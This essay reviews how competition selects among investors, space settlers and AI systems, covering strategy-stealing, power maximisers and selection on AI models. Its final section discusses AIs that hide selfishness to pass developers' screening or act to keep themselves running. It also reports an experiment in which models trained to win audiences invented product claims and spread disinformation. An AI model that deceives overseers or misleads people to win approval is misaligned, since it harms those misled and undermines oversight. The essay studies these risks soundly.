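The formula does not include investors' tastes or attitudes to risk. Someone who spends her income on preserving books has the same index as someone who spends it on burning them, if they are equally patient and equally well informed. This supports the strategy-stealing assumption, because competition removes impatience and error without affecting final goals. However, the model contains only one kind of good, and no investor's consumption can harm anyone else. In a real market, an investor who wants to preserve books would care a great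 deal whether another spent his dividends on burning them.

Survival also requires great accuracy, so a copy of a rival's strategy may have to be nearly perfect. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, measure an investor's regret, the amount by which the growth of her wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have achieved. She survives only if her regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. If it exceeds a rival's by log t, where t is the number of periods, she is left with only 1/t of the rival's wealth, even though computer scientists usually consider regret that grows like log t excellent.

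The rival here is a Bayesian who starts with a short list of theories that includes the true one and updates on the evidence. Blume and Easley note that among Bayesians who all eventually learn the truth, those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly and vanish, which puts open-minded investors at a disadvantage. But Easley and colleagues found that a Bayesian whose list misses the true theory, even slightly, loses to a slower learner who assumes less, so caution is an advantage when the world is hard to understand.

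An investor with wrong forecasts can survive if her errors shrink fast enough. In Majumdar (2026), *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, her share of consumption vanishes only if the squares of her errors add up to infinity over time. Even then, her forecasts can influence prices, because she may still own claims that pay out in rare disasters, when goods are most valuable.

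### Goals that cannot wait

If survival depends on patience, some goals are much more vulnerable than others. An agent that wants to maximize the number of books that eventually exist can wait a thousand years before buying any. But someone who wants to end a famine, keep a dying language in use or enjoy her own life has to spend now. If she invests the famine money for 500 years, she may become very rich, but she will be too late to feed the people she wanted to help.

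A great deal depends on whether the goal takes a fixed amount of money or a share of all the agent has. Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of wealth, earns 5% a year and spends 1 unit a year on feeding people. Its wealth after t years is

20 + 80 × 1.05^t,

so in the long run it has 80% as much as a rival that spends nothing. It pays for its kindness with a fifth of its wealth and never falls further behind. If it instead gives away 1% of its wealth every year, it falls further behind each year. The fixed amount is affordable only for agents that are already fairly rich, though. With a starting wealth below 20 units, the same spending would bankrupt the agent.

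An impatient agent could copy a patient one's savings plan, but it values the extra consumption today more than the influence it gives up. In complete markets the result is also efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. The impatient agent therefore has little reason to object. The result is much worse for an agent that cares about the far future as much as anyone but has present duties that its rivals lack.

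Christiano accepts that people who care less than average about the long run will have less influence over it. He thinks this might give AIs with other goals a one-time advantage, without changing how the competition works afterward. Dai objects that the one-time loss could be enormous. If people would wish, after careful thought, that they had cared more about the distant future, they are giving up influence over it by mistake.

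Patient investors still spend. The investor with a discount factor of 0.99 consumes 1% of her wealth each period, and in an economy with bounded wealth the survivors consume everything available, so selection changes who consumes but not the total. (A power maximiser, which wants growth for its own sake, isn't saving for anything and is a separate problem.) Even so, an investor is safe only until a more patient one with equally good beliefs arrives. An agent that saves to spend after the competition also needs the competition to end.

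### Growing wealth and missing markets

The claim that final goals don't matter weakens as soon as total wealth can grow without limit. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, derived an index for a growing economy that depends on relative risk aversion as well as on patience and accuracy. In the simple version that Blume and Easley work out, growth adds the term

(1 − γ)g

to an investor's index. Here g is the growth rate of total wealth, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and the term disappears. For an investor who needs four times the consumption to be twice as satisfied, γ is 0.5.

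If total wealth grows by 3% a period, an investor with a γ of 0.5 has an advantage of about 0.015 over a rival with logarithmic utility. This more than offsets her lower discount factor, 0.98 against the rival's 0.99, so she wins despite being less patient. Investors expect to be richer later, and those who tire of extra consumption more quickly than she does have less reason to save for that time. The same thing happens in a world without uncertainty, so the result has little to do with risk.

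A growing economy favours agents whose goals can't be satisfied. An agent that wants as many books as possible tends to accumulate wealth faster than one that wants a good library and would place little value on a second. In a shrinking economy, the agent that wants a good library has the advantage.

When some markets are missing, an investor can even gain by being wrong. In an example from Blume and Easley, two investors can buy only one asset, which pays back double what they put in. One of them knows this and saves a quarter of her wealth each period. The other believes it pays back triple, so he saves three-eighths. If they start with equal wealth, the one who is right owns less than 2% of their combined wealth ten periods later. She could take his money if the market offered a security that paid out whenever he was wrong, but it doesn't.

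Real markets have many such gaps. Nobody sells insurance that pays out after a rival has conquered the policyholder, and people who don't exist yet can't trade. The theory also assumes a particular kind of preference. Majumdar cites a 2020 result by Jaroslav Borovička in which an investor with less accurate forecasts can come to dominate when all investors share a more flexible form of preferences.

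A more worrying example comes from Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, whose work Blume and Easley summarise. They studied firms that try to pay their owners as much as possible over time. The best policy for such a firm is to keep a limited cash reserve and pay out the rest, but a long run of losses will almost certainly exhaust that reserve eventually, and the firm will fail. Firms that hold back more than their owners would like have a chance of surviving forever. After long enough, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not try to pay their owners as much as possible.

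### Theft, war and coalitions

The argument so far, like Christiano's model, assumes that investors keep what they own. Tomasik disputes this assumption. He argues that nearly every political institution that once looked solid has fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union, and that revolutions have often redistributed a ruling class's wealth without causing the society to collapse. He sees no reason to think that machines would respect property forever.

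He also points out that investors make different bets, some buying stock in Google and others in Pets.com, so shares of wealth would shift even in peacetime. Christiano replied that his own argument implies only that shares are "static in expectation". Luck changes who ends up rich, as in Hanson's influence drift, but each investor's expected share stays the same.

That answers the point about luck, but losses in war aren't random. People with similar values tend to live near one another, so they suffer losses together. Tomasik adds that Germany lost so much in the Second World War partly because of its government's values. Christiano concedes that if a tenth of the population held some value, everyone else might coordinate to eliminate it, and that machine intelligence wouldn't change this.

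Strategy-stealing can still work in war, since a book-lover with the same army as an arsonist should win half the time. But alliances are harder to copy than armies. Suppose three agents own 40%, 30% and 30% of the world. The two smaller agents can combine against the largest and divide its holdings, and the largest can't prevent this by copying what either of them does separately. Tomasik notes that countries sometimes band together against a leading power and sometimes hurry to join it. Agents might also choose whom to attack based on goals, and an agent whose goal the others hate would then have a disadvantage that no investment strategy can fix.

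A strong agent that expects to tax or trade with weaker neighbours for a long time gains more by leaving them enough to be productive than by robbing them, especially if they could flee to a rival. This incentive protects agents that produce something, but not those that only collect dividends, like the humans in Hanson's economy.

An agent's goal can also make it easier to threaten. The arsonist can threaten to burn the book-lover's library unless it hands over its money, but the book-lover can't make a similar threat against someone who likes fires. An agent that owns only general-purpose wealth is harder to blackmail than one that has already bought what it loves, which gives agents that can wait another advantage over those that can't.

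### Moves that only some agents can make

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith listed other ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The most familiar comes from moral constraints, since an agent that refuses to lie, steal or kill can't copy a rival whose best strategy involves all three. The problem is worst for agents that regard such acts as wrong in themselves. An agent that objects to lying only because of its usual consequences could decide to lie now so that it can do more good later.

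An agent can keep small constraints for a long time without falling far behind. If scruples reduce its growth from 5% a year to 4.9%, it still has about 62% of the wealth of a rival that started equally rich after 500 years. After 5,000 years it has less than 1%. But scruples can also help, since an agent may find partners more easily if others can see that it is honest, as when AIs show one another their goals. Whether honesty helps an agent more than it hurts probably depends on how well others can detect it.

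A related problem arises if the winning strategy does harm that the agent cares about. Suppose the cheapest way to run an economy makes its workers suffer greatly. An indifferent rival can adopt it without setting back its goal. An agent that cares about suffering could copy it too, but would have to count the suffering against whatever it achieved later, so it might rationally choose to be poorer. Agents that never consider whether their strategy is cruel have the further advantage of saving the time that would take.

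Some agents also have dependants. A machine that protects biological humans has to provide food, air and safety, while a rival machine may need only electricity and spare parts. If the cost of protection is fixed, then like the famine relief above, it is a serious burden for a poor agent and a small one for a rich agent. If a rival can threaten the humans directly, the problem is worse, because the cost of protecting them rises with the rival's power.

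Losses from unequal persuasion are harder to quantify. Some values may be easier to spread than others, whether or not they are better. A rival could gain resources by convincing their owners to want something else, and the book-lover may have no equally catchy message in reply. Market selection theory leaves out this kind of loss because its investors can learn about the world but never change one another's preferences.

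Finally, an agent that cares about its goal has to spend resources to preserve it. Christiano's naive model assumes that owners can build successors with exactly their values, but self-improvement is so risky because this is hard to do. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can copy itself freely and send the copies far away without checking their values. If these checks cost a careful agent 1% of its wealth every year, its relative wealth shrinks as quickly as that of the agent that gives 1% away. If it can solve the problem once and reuse the solution, it loses only a fixed amount.

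Complete indifference to successors also has a drawback. An agent whose descendants want all sorts of things may leave many of them, but few will share its indifference or its other traits. Selection might therefore favour a moderate degree of care, which would pass on most of an agent's traits but still fail to preserve a precise goal.

These failures do not always hurt good agents. A cruel agent may have its own taboos, and a paperclip maker may have delicate factories to defend. Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to choose the most advantaged of all possible rivals. The assumption is very unlikely to hold against every possible rival, but an agent only has to match the rivals it meets. Whether these include an especially dangerous one depends on how widely competition searches through the possibilities and whether anyone can prevent such rivals from being built.

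### Letting machines compete while people think

Christiano has also proposed using strategy-stealing to protect values that people have not yet settled. He would like people to become who they want to be, but competition pushes them to become the kind of people who can win a fight and to adopt whichever ideas spread best. Two rivals could agree to stop competing while they work out what they want, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as war, since either could give one side a lasting advantage.

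His alternative is to separate deliberation from competition. Each person gives an AI the job of earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping its owner safe. The owners can then think for as long as they like before telling their AIs how to spend what they have gained. If the AIs are competent and loyal, the conclusions people reach should hardly depend on the competition. But if the most competitive AIs are ones that seek power for themselves, people will have to empower such AIs to keep up, and deliberation and competition will become more entangled than ever.

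Persuasion makes the separation hard to maintain even with loyal AIs. People need to talk to one another to think well, but any conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. An owner who shuts out all outside influence may never discover her mistakes, but if she listens to everyone, she may give her fortune to whoever has the best persuader.

Dai objects that competition may be what has kept human thinking on course. Societies adopted better ways of reasoning partly because those that didn't were conquered or left behind. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift as aimlessly as fashions in clothing. Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check and finds the thought of losing it scary, but he doesn't consider it a reliable safeguard or the best one. He expects careful people to build other checks into their deliberation early on.

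Christiano and Dai differ most on how much is at stake. Christiano has guessed that bad deliberation might destroy about a fifth of the future's potential value, and that competition could prevent only a small part of that loss. Dai puts the loss at more than half. Both numbers are rough personal estimates. If Dai's is closer, an agent could match its rivals, keep its whole share of the world, and still lose its goal, even if it could deliberate in complete safety.

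## A race to settle space

Investors in a market can keep what they own, at least while someone enforces their property rights. But most of the matter in the universe has no owner yet, and whoever reaches a distant star first may be able to keep it. An agent that wants to fill the galaxies with libraries would have to reach them before agents with other goals, including agents whose only goal is to settle space.

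In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how such a race would affect the settlers. He wrote it partly to guide the search for alien civilisations, whose motives astronomers had mostly guessed at. Hanson set aside what the first settlers want and asked which of their descendants would be at the front after a very long time.

### Who ends up at the front

In Hanson's model, space is almost empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A craft called a seed lands at an oasis and builds a colony from whatever it finds there, and the colony launches more seeds. The settlers choose which oases to aim for, how long to stay at each one, how many seeds to send, and how fast and tough to make them. A colony that waits longer can build more seeds, but it loses time. Faster or tougher seeds use more of its resources, and a seed that flies further is more likely to hit something on the way.

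The model assumes that nobody can own an oasis before landing on it, so the first seed to arrive gets it. It also assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. In the model, settlers differ in what they want, or come to differ, and each colony is free to act on its own wishes. The race has gone on for many generations.

Suppose colonies at the frontier stay at each star for 100 years, then send seeds 50 light-years at half the speed of light. Each generation takes 200 years, so the frontier advances at a quarter of the speed of light. If each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, the number of colonies doubles every generation. Suppose one lineage leaves after 90 years instead, when each colony can launch only 600 seeds. Its number of colonies still grows by 20% a generation. After 20,000 years it is about 260 light-years ahead of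 the others, and from then on it reaches every star in its path first.

But another lineage can do the same to this one by leaving even earlier. As long as the number of settlers at the front is growing, some of them can give up part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. Hanson concludes that the frontier is stable only when, on average, one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony, however many the oasis launched. By then, the settlers at the front descend from those who gave up everything else for speed.

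Colonies would put a lot of resources into making their seeds tougher. If the danger is the same all along the route and only one seed in a trillion survives, making the seeds twice as tough raises the odds to one in a million. A colony would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

Bad luck makes some settlers fall behind, and eventually almost all of the settled region lies far behind the frontier. If these settlers keep their ancestors' preferences, they launch new seeds to chase the frontier instead of building anything lasting, though each generation tends to fall further back and has to use poorer oases. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A region like this might look empty, and he suggests that such a wave could have passed Earth long ago. Astronomers could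 test the idea by looking for the frontier, perhaps very far away, or for debris and a shortage of fast-growth resources closer to Earth.

This is an extreme case of losing share. A settler who stops to build a library keeps its goal, but its descendants never reach the front. Hanson admits that he neglected slower waves of settlers with other preferences, who might follow the first wave and use what it left. A book-lover in a later wave could still power many libraries with starlight and heavy matter that yield too little quick growth for the fastest settlers.

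### Expanding first and building later

Carl Shulman replied in a 2012 blog post that settlers with goals other than expansion don't need to expand slowly. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the other, which he called the Locusts, wants only to expand as fast as possible. In line with the strategy-stealing assumption, the first can also expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start making people happy.

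Shulman estimated that the extra goal would barely slow a probe. To settle a new star system, a probe needs an AI, maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge. Instructions to build something worthwhile at the end might add one part in a billion to this data. The data is only a small part of the probe's mass, so he suggests that the instructions might slow it by about one part in a trillion. The other civilisation would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts over 10 billion light-years. Differences in luck, such as the spacing of stars and collisions on the way, would matter far more.

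Because the universe is expanding, probes can only reach galaxies within some billions of light-years, so the race ends before this tiny handicap has much effect. In an infinite universe that was not expanding, the handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the slower civilisation would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround it.

Shulman accepts that patient settlers would burn some resources for speed, because arriving first gives them more to use later. But they would stop as the universe filled up, since there is no reason to burn the last galaxies. If they spread out in a sphere, the region within half its final radius would contain only an eighth of its volume, so settlers who burned everything in that region and nothing beyond it would still keep seven-eighths.

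Hanson had already found a milder version of his own result. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) assumes that settlers can easily defend an oasis once they occupy it, though the race for empty oases continues. A lineage at the front can then leave a few people behind at some of its oases with almost no loss of speed, so selection works only weakly against doing this. The people who stay can develop their oasis, resettle abandoned ones nearby and hold them against later arrivals. Long afterwards, the region would be full of life, and its character would depend on which frontier lineages had left people behind and what those people wanted.

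That makes the 1998 picture of a burnt-out wilderness look fragile, since very small departures from an all-out race would undo it. Hanson claimed only at least a 5% chance that the later model's assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. But the gentler version still requires a lineage that keeps up with the fastest and also wants to do something with the stars it passes.

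### A rival that wants only to expand

Shulman's argument is strongest against a rival that wants to use its galaxies for something, such as paperclips. Carlsmith considers a harder case, a power maximiser, which wants growth and resources for their own sake. He also calls these agents locusts, but came to regret the word because it makes them sound like mindless pests. They would have to be extremely intelligent to build starships and win wars, and he thinks they might well be conscious. Still, he finds it plausible that their world would be very bad, so he wouldn't want to risk it.

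A power maximiser that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would find that absurd. Carlsmith argues that an agent with any other use for a galaxy will sometimes refuse to copy a rival that burns it for speed.

But two agents with uses for their galaxies can also waste them. Suppose a book-lover and a paperclip maker hold one galaxy each, and another 100 are unclaimed. Each can burn any part of its own galaxy to send faster probes or more of them, and they divide the unclaimed galaxies in proportion to how much each burns, or equally if neither burns anything. If the paperclip maker burns its whole galaxy, the book-lover should burn its own too. It then gets 50 galaxies, whereas burning half would leave it with about 34 in all. So both burn everything and end up with 50 galaxies each, although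 they would have had 51 each if neither had burned anything.

Both would prefer an agreement to burn nothing, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that advanced agents could make one. Agents that can read each other's goals or programs may be able to check each other's intentions before departure. Enforcing the agreement after departure would be much harder. Hanson (1998) told Dai on a mailing list that if some settlers slip ahead of an agreed pace, the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The settlers would therefore have to build the agreement into their probes, or at least reach it before the probes leave.

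Now suppose that only one unclaimed galaxy is left, and the book-lover's rival is a power maximiser that burns its own galaxy to get it. The book-lover won't do the same, because that would mean burning one galaxy for a 50% chance of winning another. Even burning a little would use up more than it could expect to win. So it keeps its own galaxy and loses the last one. With 100 galaxies at stake, it would have burned its whole galaxy too. So the power maximiser gains an advantage from its goal only when the extra territory is worth less than the resources it burns to get it.

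The book-lover could offer to let the power maximiser have the last galaxy without a race. If the power maximiser wants to hold as much as possible, it should accept, because it ends up with two galaxies instead of one. Carlsmith argues that nobody can make this kind of deal with locusts, but his locusts want to burn resources as fast as possible, so they don't count the burning as a loss. His argument is convincing for agents like that but weaker for one that wants only to be large, because it also loses something in a wasteful race and might agree to avoid it.

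### What a galaxy's worth of fuel can buy

A willingness to burn galaxies is an advantage only if burning them makes much difference to speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how much. He was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and he assumed that settlers could turn matter into energy perfectly. If they make a fraction f of their resources into probes and use the rest to accelerate them, the probes travel at

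c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Settlers who use half of their resources as fuel reach about 87% of the speed of light. With 90% as fuel they reach 99.5%, and with 99% they reach 99.995%. Nobody already travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light can go 1% faster, whatever they burn.

Small differences in speed still matter over long distances. In a race of a billion light-years, probes at 99.995% of the speed of light would arrive about five million years before those at 99.5%. But dust and radiation become more dangerous at higher speeds, and eventually limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Once both sides reach that limit, neither can outrun the other by burning more fuel.

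Reaching the limit would use up little of the universe. A single solar system contains enough resources to send probes to every reachable galaxy at about 87% of the speed of light. Reaching the most extreme limit Sandberg considers would take about a hundred million times as much energy. He estimates that around 10²² stars are within reach, so this is roughly one part in a hundred trillion of the total. He concludes that his calculations don't support the view that settling space would waste a significant share of its resources.

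He allows for exceptions, and one of them favours a power maximiser. When rivals are already travelling as fast as they can, each can send more probes in the hope that one has a lucky journey and arrives first. This can use up any amount of matter. The galaxies in the example above are a case of this, and a power maximiser would go on sending probes long after the book-lover had stopped.

Starting with more resources is a more ordinary advantage. If two groups leave from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans, Sandberg finds that the richer one can win every target by sending the same probes to the same places and using its extra resources to make them faster. But a poorer group can sometimes win by gathering resources nearby first. In one of his examples, a rich group sends probes straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would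 take 361 years by the direct route, but only 214 if it first collects material from neighbouring stars. Neither strategy depends on a group's final goals, so the book-lover could use them as well as anyone.

### Whether settlers can hold what they reach

Arriving first matters much less if a later arrival can easily take a settled galaxy by force. In his 2008 model, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Sandberg adds that settlers who can turn matter into energy could destroy their own resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would always use more resources than it gained. This threat would not deter an invader that wanted something other than resources.

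A video from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, follows an analysis by Millidge of a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. The beam from a giant laser would arrive without warning. But the attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach them. It could hit stars and planets, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that had been changing course at random. A projectile flying at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards such a habitat, but a defender who saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare and would only need to nudge the projectile off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, and its engines would be visible for thousands of years.

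In this account, distance is the defender's main protection. Between two stars four light-years apart, the same projectile would arrive only about five months after the light from its launch. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) argues that war in space would reward surprise, because attacks could come from many directions, incoming asteroids would be hard to see, and the victim might not know whom to retaliate against. Branwen considers pre-emptive strikes almost certain.

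The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Branwen describes destruction, not conquest. Hanson also thought that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort without letting the attacker take its resources. Space could therefore have a defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory takes much less effort than seizing it, and still be dangerous for anything that can't move. The book-lover could scatter its libraries among billions of wandering habitats, but these would probably run less efficiently than large structures built around stars.

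Poor defences could also force an agent to spend its resources too early. Sandberg thinks most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the very distant future, when it will be much colder and the same energy will allow far more computation. Using them too soon could reduce what an agent can achieve with them by a factor of 10³⁰. Shulman grants that the need for defence might interfere with plans to wait trillions of years, though settlers could at least use their resources quickly for something they valued.

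Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics, but he is wary of how confidently people tell him that defence has the advantage in space. If they are wrong, agents with other goals would have to join an arms race against power maximisers, which would not want to end it because they like having weapons. One commenter on his talk put the chance of a defensive advantage "in most respects" at about 80%, and concluded that leaving power maximisers alone might lose about 20% of the future's value.

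That is one person's judgement, and the commenter agreed that the matter was unclear. The step from 80% to 20% also assumes that almost nothing is lost if defence has the advantage. If power maximisers still took a tenth of the universe by reaching it first, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. The commenter treats vacuum decay as a separate danger. This is a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything in its path. Strong borders would protect nobody if a small group could trigger it, and the commenter puts the chance that somebody could at perhaps 40%.

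### Where power maximisers would come from

Shulman doubts that people would deliberately make a power maximiser, because launching the first probes would take a huge collective effort and few people would support expansion for its own sake. He also doesn't expect many to appear by accident, since computers can correct copying errors far better than animals can.

Hanson thinks that, given enough generations, one or two settlers who want to win the race at any cost would be enough for their descendants to dominate the frontier. Carlsmith adds that agents' goals could change gradually. An agent that wants resources in order to build libraries might also come to want them a little for their own sake. If that helped it expand, selection would favour wanting them more for their own sake.

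How much selection can change the probes' goals depends on the number of generations. If probes hop 10 light-years at a time, crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations, and even very rare changes in goals would have time to appear and spread. Hanson's 2008 model assumes that no probe can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong instead proposed sending probes directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy, with each probe then settling the stars around it. The frontier would then be only a few generations from home, so selection would have very little opportunity to change the probes' goals.

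Long voyages would protect whatever goals the first probes carried, including those of a power maximiser that was among the first to launch. Hanson, who assumes shorter voyages, thinks people could still prevent an all-out race by coordinating in time. He thinks the crucial period for coordination begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, richer settlers with better technology may overtake anyone who leaves early without permission, but once growth at home slows, nobody can catch them.

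## AI models and AI companies under competition today

AI companies already compete for customers, and they keep the models that do well and retire those that don't. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this is enough for natural selection to act on AIs, and that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ from one another, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs seem to meet all three. An army and an advertising firm want different AIs, so there will be many kinds. Developers modify old models or imitate competitors' models, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier designs and data. Customers adopt some models much faster than others.

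Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps an AI spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. An AI that does someone's job so well that the person loses it has often behaved selfishly in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. The definition is broad enough that it could include an obedient AI that spreads only because it is popular.

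The more worrying traits come from weak constraints. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and can also commit some profitable crimes, so it will tend to do better. The first AI has the same handicap as the investor with scruples, except that its firm chose the scruples and can drop them in the next version. Hendrycks adds that an AI can spread merely by appearing useful.

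### Breeders and strays

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls AI reproduction. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; it was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that competed in the wild. Those people also have reasons to weed out models that deceive or disobey. AIs would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. They also warn that a domesticated AI may not be safe, since an army might breed AIs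 to kill, as some people breed dogs to fight.

A selfish AI that understood how people choose among models might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers ever noticing and selecting against it.

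That is a good reply about one source of selfishness, but there could be another, since an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. If some models were already selfish for that reason, screening out the ones that looked selfish would favour those that hid it best. Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the argument from self-preservation rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

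Competition might also lead companies to breed selfish AIs unintentionally. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators demand it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

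The comparison with aviation works best for dangers that customers face themselves and can recognise. An airline's customers are on the plane when it crashes, but when an AI writes a misleading advertisement or a false news post, the firm that uses it may profit while other people bear the harm. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor and that its makers understand it less well. They note that plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Those breeders chose deliberately, but only among traits they could see.

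### How much selection evolution needs

Even without breeders, competition doesn't always produce much evolution. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, makes this point with an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait).

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose half of all AI products cut corners, and each of these leaves an average of 1.1 copies in the next generation, while each careful product leaves 0.9. The covariance between cutting corners and number of copies is then 0.05, so if copies are exactly like their originals, the share that cuts corners rises from 50% to 55%. If copies resembled their originals only a fifth as strongly, the share would rise to 51%.

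The equation uses relative fitness, so a trait that helps everyone equally does not spread. Yudkowsky's example is a gene whose bearer saves the whole species from extinction. The bearer's rivals survive too, so the gene becomes no more common. Similarly, a company whose caution prevented a disaster for the whole industry would gain no advantage over its careless competitors.

Yudkowsky thinks corporations barely evolve. They compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but a spin-off may have little in common with its parent, partly because a chief executive can't be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build up over only about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, accurately enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to last the 768 generations it needs to spread. Human planners supply most of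 a corporation's complexity, and bankruptcy only removes some of their failures.

According to Yudkowsky, strong cumulative selection requires things that copy themselves accurately, differ substantially, and reproduce at very different rates because of those differences. New members must also replace a large part of the population often, and all of this must continue for many generations. AI models meet some of these conditions better than corporations do. A company can copy a model perfectly, but the copies don't differ from one another, and designers create most of the differences between one model and the next. A company that released four new models a year would need 192 years to produce 768 generations.

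A commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that one round of selection can be enough for a dangerous kind to spread if it already exists. In the example, a single tiny machine loses the circuit that stops it from copying itself, and its descendants spread without limit. A few generations of market competition are therefore unlikely to build a cunning AI out of random changes, but they could easily favour one that designers had already built.

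### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to win. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

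Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different life stories. For each item, the model in training wrote two messages, reasoning before each, and the audience chose between them. In the simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred, along with its reasoning. In the other method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each listener thought of the two messages.

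They then had each trained model compete against its original version and asked GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%.

| Task | Kind of harm | Model | Gain | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
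| Sales | Misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Populism | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Populism | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
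| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The gains extended beyond simulated customers to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

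The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning increased Llama's deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. Some of the increases are also tiny in absolute terms. Over three runs of the check, GPT-4o flagged 18 to 26 of the original Llama's 1,024 pitches, and 26 to 28 of those from the model trained with text feedback. That difference could easily be noise. Qwen's disinformation on social media tripled, which is much harder to dismiss.

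El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models again became more persuasive. On average, populism and misrepresentation rose by nearly a fifth, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation on social media fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Training a model to win can therefore make it less honest, but how much and in what way depends on the audience.

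The experiment shows that the models' behaviour changed, but it is much weaker evidence that their goals did. The training altered the models themselves rather than just giving them a new instruction. But a model that has learned to write like a successful salesman may invent a silicone case without wanting anything. El and Zou tested the models only on new items of the same kinds used in training. A model would show evidence of a new goal if it sought approval in quite different tasks, found new ways to get it, or resisted training that would make it honest again.

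The competition was also fairly mild, because each draft in training competed only against another draft by the same model. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen drafts, so some of the change may come from the extra training rather than from selecting the winning drafts.

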